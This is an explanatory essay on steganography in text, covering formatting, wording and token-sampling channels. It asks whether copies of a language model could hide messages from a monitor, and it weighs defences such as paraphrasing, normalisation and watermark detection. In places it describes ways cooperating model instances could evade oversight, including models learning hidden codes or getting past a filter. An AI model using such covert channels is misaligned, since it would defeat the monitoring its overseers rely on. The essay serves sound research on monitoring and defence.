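# Formatting as a Hidden Channel Between Copies of a Language Model

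## How the look of a text can carry a message

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, such as a picture, a recording or a text. Encryption, by contrast, makes a message unreadable but does not hide that it exists. In a text, the message can be hidden in the formatting. Two texts with the same words can differ in their spacing, capitals or bullet symbols. If the writer and reader have agreed what those differences stand for, the text carries a second message that other readers miss.

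Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, make formatting choices whenever they write a heading or a list. In systems built from several agents, much of that text goes to another model, often another instance, or running copy, of the same one. All instances of a model have the same weights (the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how the model responds), but each has its own context, the text it is working from. People who oversee such a system can read the messages between instances or have a program rewrite them on the way. But cooperating instances could put information into the formatting, where someone checking the meaning would not look and a rewriting program might leave it unchanged.

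### Prisoners, wardens and leaky programs

Researchers usually describe the situation with the prisoners' problem, a story Gustavus Simmons devised in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells can communicate only through messages carried by the warden's agents. The warden allows this in the hope of fooling one of them with a forged or altered message, but insists on reading everything. The prisoners want to plan an escape, so they need to hide their plans inside messages that look innocent. Simmons had a real case in mind. Anderson recounts in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, for example, the number of missiles but not their location. Each side had to work out how the other's equipment might secretly transmit the information it was supposed to withhold.

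The story has a sender, a receiver, and a monitor between them (the "warden" of the older literature). Anderson distinguishes passive monitors, who only watch and raise the alarm, from active ones, who alter the messages. Researchers usually assume that the monitor knows the general method and lacks only the secret key. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) adds the receiver's behaviour to what the monitor can examine. A hidden message is useful only if it changes what the receiver does, so the monitor can also compare the receiver's decisions with those of a similar agent that does not know the code.

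The term "covert channel" comes from Lampson's (1973) *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, which asks how a customer can run someone else's program on private data without the program passing that data back to its owner. The program could write the data to a file the owner can open. Less obviously, it could encode the data in the bill for its services, or slow the machine down in a pattern that a second program can observe. Lampson used "covert channel" only for routes "not intended for information transfer at all", like the slowdown, and classed the bill as a legitimate channel because the owner must get a copy anyway. By that definition, a formatted message is closer to the bill. Later usage is looser. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, counts invisible characters and runs of spaces in an agent's outgoing messages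 as covert channels. In this wider sense, a covert channel is any way of passing information through something that was not meant to carry it.

Two of Lampson's observations apply directly to text. The first is that restricting the form of the bill can cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes "more far-reaching measures". The second is that if the program has any effect on the machine, however small, a suitable code will get information through the noisy channel reliably, though slowly.

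### Formatting, wording and content

Bennett's *Linguistic Steganography* (2004) describes a range of ways to hide a message in text, from changing the formatting of an existing text, to changing its words, to generating a new text. Anwar and colleagues classify the channels by where the signal is, which is more useful for thinking about defences.

A formatting channel ("structural") uses spacing, characters, capitals, list style or markup, and leaves the wording and meaning unchanged. For example, a shopping list can have a dash or an asterisk in front of each item, and the shopper buys the same things. A wording channel ("syntactic") varies the words or grammar but keeps the meaning fixed, as when a note calls a parcel "large" instead of "big". A content channel ("semantic") varies what the text tells its reader. For example, two restaurant reviews can both be true even though only one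 mentions the view.

Formatting can be hard to separate from content. Turning a list into a paragraph requires connecting words, and a "because" or a "then" between two items adds a relation that the list left open. Numbering can also add meaning, as in a recipe, where it gives the order of the steps. Anwar and colleagues treat the choice between numbered and dashed lists as formatting in their experiment with loan summaries, which is reasonable for a handful of facts about an applicant.

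Order is probably the hardest case. Many programs exchange data as labelled fields, and most of them work the same whether the name or the date comes first. Metere therefore counts field order as a place to hide a message, which a filter can block by sorting the fields. The order of points in an argument does affect meaning, because readers take what comes first to be important. A workable test is to treat a choice as formatting or wording if changing it would neither add nor remove anything for a reader who cares only about the subject. The answer depends on the document, so no list of features can settle it in advance.

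### Counting capacity

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon's 1948 paper that founded information theory, measures information by the logarithm of the number of messages the sender could have chosen, when all are equally likely. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A switch with two positions stores one bit, and a teletype that can send any of 32 symbols conveys five bits with each, because 2⁵ = 32. This measure doesn't depend on what the messages mean, so list markers can carry information just as letters of the alphabet do.

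Suppose a text has k places where the writer picks among m options, all equally acceptable, and each pick is independent of the others. There are m ways to fill the first place, m × m ways to fill the first two, and mᵏ ways to fill them all. The payload, meaning the hidden message, can therefore be as large as

log₂(mᵏ) = k × log₂(m) bits.

The formula is older than Shannon's paper. Plus' *Information* credits it to Hartley, who measured the information in a string of n symbols from an alphabet of s symbols as n log s.

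Markdown supplies a real case with m = 3. It is a notation for formatting text with ordinary keyboard symbols, and chatbots use it heavily. A writer can begin a list item with a hyphen, an asterisk or a plus sign. Markdown's creator reports in Daring Fireball's *Unordered Lists in Markdown* (2017) that he uses all three, "depending on my mood". Take a document with twelve list items:

| What the writer is free to choose | Possible patterns | Capacity |
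|---|---:|---:|
| A marker for each of the 12 items | 531,441 | 19.0 bits |
| One marker for each of 4 separate lists | 81 | 6.3 bits |
| One marker for the whole document | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Nothing: a rule fixes the marker | 1 | 0 bits |

Nineteen bits can identify one entry in a catalogue of half a million. A writer who uses the same marker throughout a document, chosen from three, can convey only log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits, however many items the document has.

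The top row is an unrealistic upper limit, because a list that mixes its markers looks careless, and under the common Markdown specification a change of marker starts a new list. The model's habits also lower the figure. Suppose a model uses hyphens 90% of the time and each of the other two markers 5% of the time. If its text has to keep those frequencies to look normal, each marker carries about 0.57 bits, compared with 1.58 for a free choice, and twelve markers carry just under seven bits. Anderson notes that, in general, a repetitive cover text has less room for a payload, and that the more text a monitor sees, the better it can estimate what is normal and the more slowly the sender has to work.

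Small capacities add up. A document-wide choice of marker (three options), of capitals in headings (two) and of bold or plain key terms (two) gives twelve combinations, or about 3.6 bits. At that rate, 36 documents could carry a 128-bit encryption key. For some purposes a single bit is enough, such as whether to accept or reject an application. Metere concedes that an agent can always leak one bit by sending a message or staying silent. Metere therefore asks the defender to reduce capacity and measure what remains, as the mutual information between the input bits and the output bits.

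### Unnoticed, durable, large

How much a channel can carry is separate from whether anyone would notice the payload and whether it would survive an edit. People often conflate the three when they call a channel "hidden".

Whether a channel is noticeable depends on who is looking. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes zero-width characters, which a reader can't see on the page but a program that lists the characters finds immediately. Conversely, Bennett points out that a generated text can look normal to a computer but be plainly ungrammatical or nonsensical to a person. An attacker in codebreaking has to read the message, but according to Bennett, a monitor looking for steganography succeeds by detecting that a message exists.

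Hidden messages differ in how well they survive changes to the text. Zero-width characters can carry many bits, but all of them are lost if a filter deletes the characters or someone retypes the page. The choice of one list marker for a whole document is visible and carries 1.6 bits, but it may survive a lot of editing because every item repeats it. If nine of twelve markers are intact, the receiver can still tell which one the sender chose.

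In *Techniques for data hiding* (1995), Bender, Gruhl and Morimoto wrote that there is always this trade-off between the amount of hidden data and how well it survives modification. One of their methods for photographs slightly shifted the brightness of many pairs of points and usually stored a single bit. In a typical small picture, they could detect that bit with 98% to 99.9% certainty, and with 85% certainty after lossy compression. Overwriting the least significant part of every pixel stores far more, but such methods tend not to survive changes to the image.

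Making a hidden message harder to notice can also make it easier to remove. Anderson describes schemes in which one hidden bit depends jointly on a group of positions. Larger groups leave a fainter statistical trace. But a change at any one position can flip the bit, so the larger the group, the more damage an active monitor does by adding a little noise.

### What two instances share

Anderson showed that a sender can hide a message using only the receiver's public encryption key, though the simple form of the scheme fails against an active monitor. Anderson notes that most writing on steganography had assumed the sender and receiver must share a secret beforehand, so that both know where in the text to look.

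Two instances of one model have the same weights, so they share habits of layout and react to a given text in broadly the same way. Their contexts differ, however, and one instance may have information to pass on because it has read a file that the other has not. The loan-summary experiment of Anwar and colleagues has this structure, with the same model doing both the writing and the reading in separate runs that never interact.

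Even with shared weights, the instances need a convention about which feature counts and what each option stands for. A user, a developer or an attacker could supply it by giving both instances the same rule. That is the simplest route and perhaps the easiest to discover, since the rule is then written in each context, where a monitor with access can read it.

Training could also create a convention, which would then be in the weights of every copy, with no written rule to find. Anwar and colleagues list earlier studies that induced hidden codes by prompting or by further training on examples, and one where such behaviour emerged when models trained against an overseer. They also describe a small model that learned by trial and reward while a filter banned certain characters, and began to use look-alike characters instead. Getting past a filter is quite different from sharing a code between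 two instances, but the example shows that reward can shape formatting without anyone specifying the result.

The remaining possibility is that the instances share a default. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station may both walk to the big clock, because each expects the other to think of it. Game theorists call such a meeting place a focal point. Instances with identical weights might also choose the same "obvious" code independently. This argument seems weaker than the other two, which working demonstrations support. The instances would have to choose the same feature and give each option the same meaning. Different contexts, and the randomness with which models usually pick their words, make their guesses less likely to match.

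Shared formatting habits also help the monitor somewhat. A strong common habit leaves little room for a hidden message and makes departures from the habit easier to spot. And if training has put a convention for encoding messages into the weights, anyone who can run another copy of the model could, in principle, use it to decode them.

### Paraphrasing and normalisation

An active monitor can paraphrase the message. American postal censors did this to telegrams in the Second World War. Anderson tells of one who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", which prompted the reply "is father dead or deceased?" Today the paraphraser is usually a language model. It does not need to know the code to remove a signal in the word choice, because it replaces the sender's words. Its effect on formatting is less certain, because a model told to keep every detail may well keep the headings and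 lists. A content channel, which carries its signal in the meaning of the text, survives even a perfect paraphrase. Paraphrasing can also damage an innocent message. Because a model's output varies between runs, the only way to know what a paraphraser removes is to test it.

Normalisation uses a fixed rule to turn every variant of a text's presentation into one standard form. The same censors came close to it when they replaced loose stamps and blank paper. The rule reduces m in the counting formula to 1, and log₂(1) is zero. Writers already do this for tidiness. The checking rule in ota-meshi's *bullet list marker style*, for example, can rewrite every bullet in a set of documents to the same marker, which would remove all nineteen bits in the example above. Metere applies the idea to security with a filter that strips invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters with the usual ones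 and puts data fields in a standard order. Anyone can check such a rule, because the same input always gives the same output. But it acts only on the variants that its author thought to list, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. It also doesn't affect word choice, such as "big" or "large". It can do harm where presentation affects meaning, as in the programming language Python, where the spaces at the start of a line help determine what the program does.

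## Documents marked by spaces and apostrophes

People hid messages in formatting long before there were computers. In 1605 Francis Bacon devised a cipher that needs only two typefaces, A and B. Each letter of the hidden message becomes a group of five As and Bs, which allows 32 combinations, more than enough for an alphabet. The printer then sets any innocent text of the right length, using the code to choose each letter's typeface. Each letter of the cover text carries one bit, so a hidden word of ten letters needs fifty letters of cover text.

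Copying the page out by hand or reprinting it in a single typeface preserves the words but erases the hidden message. Irregular printing can also damage the message. Some people who believe that Bacon wrote Shakespeare's plays claimed to have found the cipher in the First Folio, the 1623 collection of the plays. The American codebreakers William and Elizebeth Friedman refuted them in 1957. The Folio's printers used many typefaces, not two, and the printing practices of the time would have garbled any message. With that much accidental variation, a determined reader can probably produce some words by choosing which letters to count as As and which as Bs.

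In the 1990s, computer networks made documents cheap to distribute but also easy to copy illegally, which gave publishers a new use for such marks. In *Electronic Marking and Identification Techniques to Discourage Document Copying*, Brassil, Low and colleagues proposed giving each copy a unique codeword that readers would not notice. A publisher who found a pirated copy could work out who had received the original. The patent *Document copying deterrent method* describes a codebook that links each arrangement of the page to a subscriber. Line-shift coding moves a line of text slightly up or down, and word-shift coding moves a word slightly left or right.

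These marks can survive a photocopier or a fax machine, which distort the page but roughly preserve its layout. According to *Performance comparison of two text marking methods*, line shifts generally lead to fewer detection errors than word shifts. The system in *Document Identification To Discourage Illicit Copying* marks a line both vertically and horizontally, in case copying distorts one direction. Retyping the document destroys the marks, and so does saving it as plain text, which does not record where a line sits on the page.

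### One space or two

Plain text records how many spaces follow a full stop. In October 2022 a Twitter user asked Elon Musk how Tesla had caught an employee who leaked company data in 2008. According to NDTV, Musk replied that Tesla had sent everyone emails that looked identical, but that each was "coded with either one or two spaces between sentences". If one space stands for 0 and two for 1, the gaps in an email form a binary number, and the sender can keep a list of who received which number.

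Each extra gap doubles the number of versions, so n gaps can distinguish up to 2ⁿ recipients. The Intercept calculates that an email of nine sentences could have 512 versions, enough for Tesla's staff, reportedly fewer than 400 people in October 2008. The figure of 512 includes a gap after the last sentence. Nine sentences have only eight gaps between them, which gives 256 versions, so reaching 512 takes ten sentences.

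A leaker who passes on only part of the email is harder to identify. A newspaper extract with three gaps has eight possible patterns, so if the sender spread the codes evenly over 400 people, about 50 of them received the same one. A longer email lets the sender repeat the code. With 27 gaps, each nine-bit number fits three times, so the sender can still identify the recipient if one space goes missing.

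It's uncertain whether Tesla did any of this. The Intercept points out that Ashlee Vance's 2015 biography of Musk gives a different account, in which Musk retyped the leaked letter in Word, printed it, and searched the printer logs for a document of the same size. The Sunday Times and Gawker reported that the investigation involved fingerprints from a printout near a copier. The spacing story also doesn't fit the leak well. The blog Valleywag had published a letter from a "Tesla insider" who wrote that the company had only about $9 million in cash, and an employee apologised four days later for writing it. Spacing in company emails can expose someone who forwards or pastes an email, but not someone who writes their own letter. Musk may have been thinking of another leak, or misremembering. The arithmetic is correct either way, but the case is weak evidence that anyone has caught a leaker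 like this.

Forwarding the email keeps the mark, and copying and pasting it as plain text usually does too. Retyping the email or replacing its double spaces with single ones normally removes the mark. Publishing the email on the web can hide it, because browsers normally display a run of ordinary spaces as one. Two employees can find the differences by comparing their copies with a suitable program. The differences may be in the spacing or in the wording, as in a 2009 email in which Musk reportedly varied "I am" and "I'm".

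### "Red handed"

The best-documented case concerns song lyrics. Genius runs a website where fans transcribe and annotate lyrics, and Google displays lyrics in a box above its search results. In its complaint against Google and LyricFind, one of Google's suppliers, Genius (2019) alleged that the lyrics in some of these boxes matched its own character for character. Two people who carefully transcribe the same song will write mostly the same words, so Genius wanted a mark that nobody could produce by listening.

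From August 2016, the lyrics site Genius put a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes into some of its lyrics. With straight apostrophes as dots and curly ones as dashes, the pattern spelled "red handed" in Morse code. Any other pattern fixed in advance would have worked as well. The phrase takes 22 apostrophes. Each can be straight or curly, so there are about 4.2 million possible patterns. Writers' habits make some patterns more likely than others, but an accidental match is still very unlikely.

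Genius used the same pattern in every marked song, so the apostrophes showed only whether a text came from Genius, which is one bit of information. The other apostrophe positions made that identification reliable. The spacing in the Tesla emails, if they existed, would have distinguished hundreds of recipients.

For a systematic test, Genius marked the lyrics of a random sample of new songs between October and December 2018. The songs had to be in English or Spanish, be reasonably popular, and contain enough apostrophes to hold the pattern. Genius then searched Google for them every day. Google showed a lyrics box for 271 of the 301 songs, and 116 of those boxes (43%) contained the pattern.

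This is strong evidence that the text in those boxes originally came from Genius's pages, but it doesn't show who copied it or how many times it was copied. Salgar (2019), in *How we help you find lyrics in Google Search*, replied for Google that the company does not "crawl or scrape" websites for lyrics and licenses them from third parties. LyricFind said in a statement, reproduced in full in Music Business Worldwide's *LyricFind*, that its staff often start with a copy of the lyrics from one of many sources and then correct it. The company denied taking lyrics from Genius's site, but conceded that its team might have "unknowingly sourced Genius lyrics from another location". The pattern can't rule that out, because another website that pasted the lyrics from Genius would have had the same apostrophes.

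LyricFind also argued that the problem was tiny, about 100 lyrics in a database of nearly 1.5 million. That comparison is misleading, because Genius had marked only a sample of songs and could not have detected copying in the rest. The 43% figure is a better guide to copying among popular new songs, though it can't be extended to the whole database either.

The Wall Street Journal reported the dispute in June 2019. According to Genius' *Written Statement for the Record* (2019), sent to a committee of the US House of Representatives, the pattern vanished from Google's boxes almost as soon as the newspaper contacted Google, while the lyrics stayed the same. In August Genius therefore devised a second mark and kept it secret. It replaced a few ordinary spaces with four-per-em spaces, which look the same on screen but have a different Unicode number. Their placement spelled "Genius" in Morse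 code.

Genius put the apostrophe mark in one group of songs, the space mark in a second group, and both in a third. It found the space mark in Google's boxes for songs from the second and third groups, but it never found the apostrophe mark, which the third group's lyrics had lost before reaching Google's boxes. From this it estimated that about 40% of the boxes for new music contained lyrics copied from its site. Search Engine Land's *Genius sues Google and LyricFind for more than $50 million in damages* reports that Genius counted more than 1,000 boxes with the space mark, 828 of them still online when it sued.

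Genius concluded that someone was deliberately hiding the copying. The timing does suggest a reaction to the publicity, but a simple rule that makes every apostrophe straight would have had the same effect, whether its author wanted to hide something or just to tidy up. Such a rule erases the mark carried by the apostrophes and leaves the spaces alone. Whatever happened between Genius's site and Google's, the third group shows that normalising one feature at a time can remove one formatting channel completely and leave another working.

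Copying and pasting can preserve both marks. Retyping normally destroys them, because a typist reproduces the words, while the keyboard or word processor determines which apostrophes and spaces appear. The Intercept groups the apostrophes with changes to sentence structure, as marks that might survive retyping, but the wording of the lyrics is the same whichever apostrophes are used.

The courts never decided what the marks proved. Genius had sued under state law, with claims that included breach of contract and unfair competition. In August 2020, Judge Brodie dismissed the case in *Genius Media Group Inc. v. Google LLC* (2020) because the claims were in substance copyright claims, which the Copyright Act preempts when they are brought under state law. Music publishers or songwriters usually own the copyright in lyrics, and Genius displays them under licence. The U.S. Court of Appeals for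 the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Genius Media Group Inc. v. Google LLC* (2022). Judges accept the facts in a complaint as true when they decide whether to dismiss it, so the courts had no reason to examine the apostrophes. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2023 (SCOTUSblog, *ML Genius Holdings LLC v. Google LLC*).

### A text with no ordinary spaces

*Innamark* (Hellmeier, Norkowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that changes every space in a text, whereas Genius changed only a few per song. The program can hide any short piece of data in plain text, for example to mark a document before a company shares it or to label the output of a language model.

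Unicode has 17 space characters that take up room on the line. Hellmeier and colleagues compared their widths and checked which ones survived in text files, Word documents, PDFs, emails and Microsoft Teams. They kept five that look like an ordinary space and passed most of these tests. One marks the start of the message and the other four encode it. With four characters to choose from, each space in the message holds two bits, so four spaces store one byte, enough for one English letter. The program repeats the message until it has replaced every ordinary space in the text.

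To measure capacity, they took a million English Wikipedia articles and lengthened the hidden message one byte at a time until it no longer fitted. The average article had about 2,514 characters and could hold a message of 93 bytes. They report this as 0.04 "bits/character", but the 93 must be bytes, because the message grew by whole bytes and because 93 bits, at two bits per space, would fill fewer than fifty of the several hundred spaces in an article of that length. Ninety-three bytes are 744 bits, or about 0.3 bits per character, which is enough for five 128-bit encryption keys in a fairly short article. UniSpaCh, an older method that adds extra narrow spaces between words and at the ends of paragraphs, stored about 21 times as much, but it makes the text longer and the cursor moves oddly when someone uses the arrow keys.

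Innamark avoids both of these signs because it replaces one character with another. Innamark assesses visibility using the widths of the spaces, several measures of how far the text had changed, and an in-house check that involved moving the cursor through samples, so how many readers would notice is unknown. A program would detect the marking immediately because a marked text contains no ordinary spaces, which almost never happens in clean English text of any length. The file also grows because each look-alike space takes three bytes in the usual encoding instead of one.

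For the robustness test, Hellmeier and colleagues replaced a random block of each article with a single letter and tried to recover the message from what was left. They did this with a name of four letters and with a passage of 455 characters:

| Share of the article replaced | Short message recovered | Long message recovered |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 86% | 1% |
| 50% | 75% | 0% |
| 90% | 34% | 0% |

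The short message does well because it needs only about 21 spaces, so an average article holds around 17 copies, and one intact copy is enough. No other method in the comparison recovered it from more than half of the articles after half the text was removed. The figures for the long message are harder to interpret because it needs over 1,800 spaces, several times what the average article has, and so can't have fitted into most of the articles. Much of the failure was probably due to lack of room rather than damage from the edit.

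The message survived changes of font, size and colour, as well as copying and pasting through Word, email, Teams, WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger and X. With PDFs, the result depended on the viewer. Adobe Acrobat Reader turned some of the special spaces into ordinary ones when the text was copied out, while PDF24 Reader preserved them. Retyping always destroyed the message, as it did for all ten methods in the comparison.

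The four-per-em space that Genius had used did worse in these tests. It survived in text files and Teams but not in Word documents, PDFs or emails. If the same was true in 2019, the marked lyrics probably reached Google by a more direct route, such as a program that copied text from a web page into a database.

Software that passes text between two agents may also forward the characters unchanged, and the hidden message with them. A language model that writes the text out again would probably use ordinary spaces, as a typist would, though Hellmeier and colleagues didn't test this. They acknowledge that someone who knows the method can destroy the message by replacing the special spaces at random. Turning every kind of space into the ordinary one, as some forms of Unicode normalisation largely do, would remove all 744 bits.

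## Messages and watermarks in word choice, and what paraphrasing does to them

Making every space in a text the same doesn't remove a message hidden in the wording. The simplest way to hide one is with synonyms. The writer and reader agree on pairs of words, with one word in each pair standing for 0 and the other for 1. As with list markers, the capacity depends on the number of places where the writer has a choice and the number of options at each, so ten choices between two synonyms carry ten bits.

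Few synonyms are interchangeable everywhere. People drink strong tea, not powerful tea, and "a big number of people" sounds odd. A program that swaps words from a fixed list makes mistakes like these, which a careful reader may notice. It also changes how often each word appears, and a monitor with enough text can measure that. Language models avoid most awkward substitutions because they estimate how likely each possible next word is in context.

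### Hiding a message in a model's random choices

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and separate software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Because encrypted data also looks random, someone who controls the software can use an encrypted message instead of random numbers to pick the tokens. A receiver who runs the same model on the same preceding text can recover the message from the tokens.

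According to *Shifting-Merging* (2025), this kind of hiding grew out of a link with data compression. A compressor gives likely tokens short codes and unlikely tokens long ones. Running it in reverse turns random bits into likely tokens. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15% to three possible next tokens, A, B and C. Huffman coding, a standard compression method, gives them the codes 0, 10 and 11. Decoding random bits with these codes produces A half the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each. The text still reads well, but A is a little too rare and C too common.

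Whether that matters depends on what the monitor can measure. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the monitor's task as a choice between two explanations of a text: either it is ordinary, or it has a message in it. The security of a scheme depends on how far apart the two probability distributions are, which Cachin measures by their relative entropy:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log₂(P(x) / Q(x)).

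Here P(x) is the probability of the text x in ordinary writing, and Q(x) is its probability when the sender is hiding a message. A scheme is perfectly secure if D is zero, which happens only when the two distributions are identical. No statistical test can then reliably detect the message, as Wang and Moulin explain in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*.

In the Huffman example, D is about 0.047 bits per token. If every token offered the same three choices independently, a monitor with a fixed false-alarm rate could halve its chance of missing the message with roughly every 21 extra tokens in a long text.

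Cachin warns that the definition treats a string of random bits as a perfect hiding place if the prisoners normally exchange random bits, but "no warden would allow the prisoners to use one-time pad encryption!" The guarantee therefore depends on how accurately normal messages are described. That description is unusually accurate for two instances of a known model, because the monitor expects the model's ordinary output and anyone with the weights can calculate how likely each token was.

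### Perfect security

For a long time, perfectly secure schemes existed only for very simple kinds of cover text. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, found a method for any distribution that the sender and receiver can calculate, including that of a language model. They proved that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling. A coupling is a table of joint probabilities whose rows and columns add up to totals fixed in advance. For one encrypted bit and the three tokens above, it could look like this:

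| Encrypted bit | Token A | Token B | Token C | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 10% | 25% | 15% | 50% |
| Total | 60% | 25% | 15% | 100% |

If the bit is 0, the sender always writes A. If it is 1, the sender writes A 20% of the time, B 50% and C 30%. The bottom row matches the model's own probabilities exactly, so the monitor has nothing to detect. A receiver who sees B or C knows that the bit was 1. After an A, 0 is five times as likely as 1, so the receiver needs later tokens to determine the bit. On average, this token gives the receiver 0.61 bits of information.

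Many other tables have the same totals, and all of them are perfectly secure. Some are useless: if both rows had the proportions 60:25:15, the token would tell the receiver nothing. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also proved which table conveys the most. The information that the token S gives about the encrypted message X is

I(X;S) = H(X) + H(S) − H(X,S),

where H is entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty. The totals fix H(X) and H(S), so the best table is the one with the smallest joint entropy H(X,S). The table above is the best for this example. No scheme can average more than H(S), which is 1.35 bits here, and a token that the model is certain of carries nothing.

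Finding the best table is computationally hard when there are many rows and columns, so the method uses a fast approximation that comes within one bit of the minimum. It divides the message into blocks. At each token, it picks the block the receiver is still most uncertain about, builds a table for it, and updates the receiver's probabilities.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested this on random 80-bit messages, using the 2019 language model GPT-2 as well as speech and image models. The distributions of outputs with and without a hidden message differed by no more than rounding error. With three earlier methods, the difference was many orders of magnitude larger. With its largest blocks, the new method also conveyed more information per token than the earlier ones in all three media, but processing those blocks took about ten times as long as running the model.

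Perfect security doesn't guarantee that a message arrives without errors. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) lists bit errors and slow computation as the method's drawbacks. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues had found fewer than one error in a million bits with their settings, so slow computation seems the more serious drawback. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) adds that the approximation steadily wastes some capacity.

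### Undetectable but fragile

All of this assumes that the text arrives exactly as the sender wrote it. To decode a token, the receiver has to rebuild the sender's table, which depends on every earlier token. If a paraphraser changes, adds or deletes one word near the beginning, the model gives different probabilities for what follows, and the receiver uses the wrong tables from then on. A few small edits will therefore usually ruin the rest of the message, even though no statistical test could have detected it.

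Schroeder de Witt and colleagues name this weakness as one of their main limitations and suggest that error-correcting codes might help on noisy channels. The weakness is consistent with Cachin's definition, which covers only monitors who watch without altering the text, so a scheme can meet the definition even if its messages don't survive editing.

These schemes are awkward for instances of a model for two more reasons. The sender and receiver get the same probabilities only if they share the same context as well as the same weights, and two instances usually have different contexts. An instance also doesn't normally control the software that picks its tokens. The experiments therefore show what someone running that software could do, and are much weaker evidence about what an instance could do just by writing.

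### The green-list watermark

A company that wants to recognise its own model's text has nearly the opposite priorities. It can announce that a mark exists, but the mark should survive editing. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, designed a scheme for this that many later watermarks build on. For each new token, the software does the following:

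1. It runs the model, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score.
2. It puts the previous token through a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns it into a number, and uses the result to start a random number generator.
3. With that generator, it divides the vocabulary into a green list, containing a share q of the tokens, and a red list containing the rest.
4. It adds a constant to the score of every green token, then converts the scores into probabilities.
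5. It picks the next token at random according to those probabilities.

A typical constant of 2 raises the odds of a green token against a red one about sevenfold. If the two tokens were equally likely before, the green one now has an 88% chance of being chosen over the red one. But if the model was 99% sure of a red token, such as "Obama" after "Barack", that token still has at least a 93% chance. The watermark is therefore weak in predictable text, where the model has little choice of token.

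The detector doesn't need the model. Anyone who knows the hash function and the generator can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. In clean text of T tokens, about qT should be green by chance. If g of them are, the detector calculates

z = (g − qT) / √(Tq(1 − q)).

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance predicts, and the denominator is the standard deviation expected by chance. For a text with T = 200, q = 0.5 and g = 130, the excess is 30 and the standard deviation is about 7.07, so z is about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which unwatermarked text should pass only about three times in 100,000.

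Their own marks were stronger than this example. In about 500 texts of 200 tokens each, from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, an average of 159.5 tokens per text were green, which gives a z of about 8.4. The detector found 98.4% of the marked texts. Most of the texts it missed were predictable, often passages the model had memorised. It missed none of the 375 texts in which the model had the most freedom in word choice.

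The false-alarm rate is accurate only if each token is independent evidence. If a clean text repeats two tokens many times, and the second happens to be green after the first, every repetition adds to the excess of green tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each repeated pair only once. This seems especially relevant to messages between agents, which may repeat phrases and field names many times.

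Editing damages this watermark much less than it damages a message hidden by coupling. Whether a token counts as green or red depends only on that token and the one before it, so changing one token can affect the colour of at most two. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a stricter version of the scheme that never uses red tokens. Someone who knows the lists changes 200 of 1,000 tokens in the most damaging way possible. This turns at most 400 tokens red, and the remaining 600 green tokens still give a z of 6.3.

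### What a paraphrase leaves behind

A paraphraser changes far more than a fifth of the tokens, but it tends to keep names, technical terms and stock phrases. Every pair of tokens that survives keeps its colour.

Suppose that paraphrasing leaves 40% of the excess in the worked example. The 200 tokens now contain 112 green ones instead of 130, and z falls to about 1.7. Roughly one clean text in 22 would score as high by chance, so this evidence is too weak to justify accusing a writer. With 800 tokens and the same weakened signal, the excess is 48, the standard deviation is 14.1 and z is about 3.4. Quadrupling the length doubles z because the excess grows in proportion to the length, while the random variation grows only with its square root. At this signal strength, a text would need around 1,100 tokens to pass the threshold of 4.

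The detector needs much more text as the signal weakens. If the paraphraser left 20% of the excess instead of 40%, the detector would need about 4,400 tokens, and if it left none, no amount of text would be enough.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2024), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, measured how well a watermark can be detected after paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 or by Dipper, a specialised paraphrasing model. They reported the chance that a watermarked text scores higher than an unmarked one, where 50% is guessing. This chance was above 99.9% before paraphrasing. After paraphrasing, it was above 85% for texts of about 200 tokens and above 90% for texts that had started with about 600. Part of the loss came from shortening, since GPT-3.5 cut the longer texts to about 300 tokens on average. People who tried to remove the watermark by rewriting texts by hand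 were better at removing it than the programs, but the detector could still usually recognise their versions after about 800 tokens, with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000.

These numbers are dated, because GPT-3.5 is several generations old and a 2026 model can probably reword a text more thoroughly without losing its meaning. But the relation between length and evidence doesn't depend on the paraphraser. This is a problem for a monitor who paraphrases messages to remove a wording channel, because if some of the signal survives each time, a receiver can add it up over many messages.

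### Detecting a mark and recovering a payload

The green-list watermark shows only whether text came from the marked model. Companies may also want to record which account requested the text, which takes a payload of many bits. The usual approach extends the green-list method. In MPAC, a 2024 version, the preceding tokens determine both how to divide the vocabulary and which bit of the payload the next token helps encode. In its simplest form, one half of the vocabulary is green if that bit is 0, and the other half is green if it is 1. The decoder counts each token as a vote for 0 or 1 and takes the majority for each bit.

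The votes that a one-bit watermark could pool now have to serve several separate decisions. Suppose the texts in the worked example each contain an 8-bit payload instead of a single mark. If the tokens divide evenly among the bits and vote independently, the results are as follows:

| Text | z for a single mark | Votes per payload bit | Chance that a given bit is right | Chance that all 8 are right |
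|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 tokens, unaltered | 4.2 | 25 | 94% | 61% |
| 200 tokens, paraphrased | 1.7 | 25 | 73% | 8% |
| 800 tokens, paraphrased | 3.4 | 100 | 89% | 38% |

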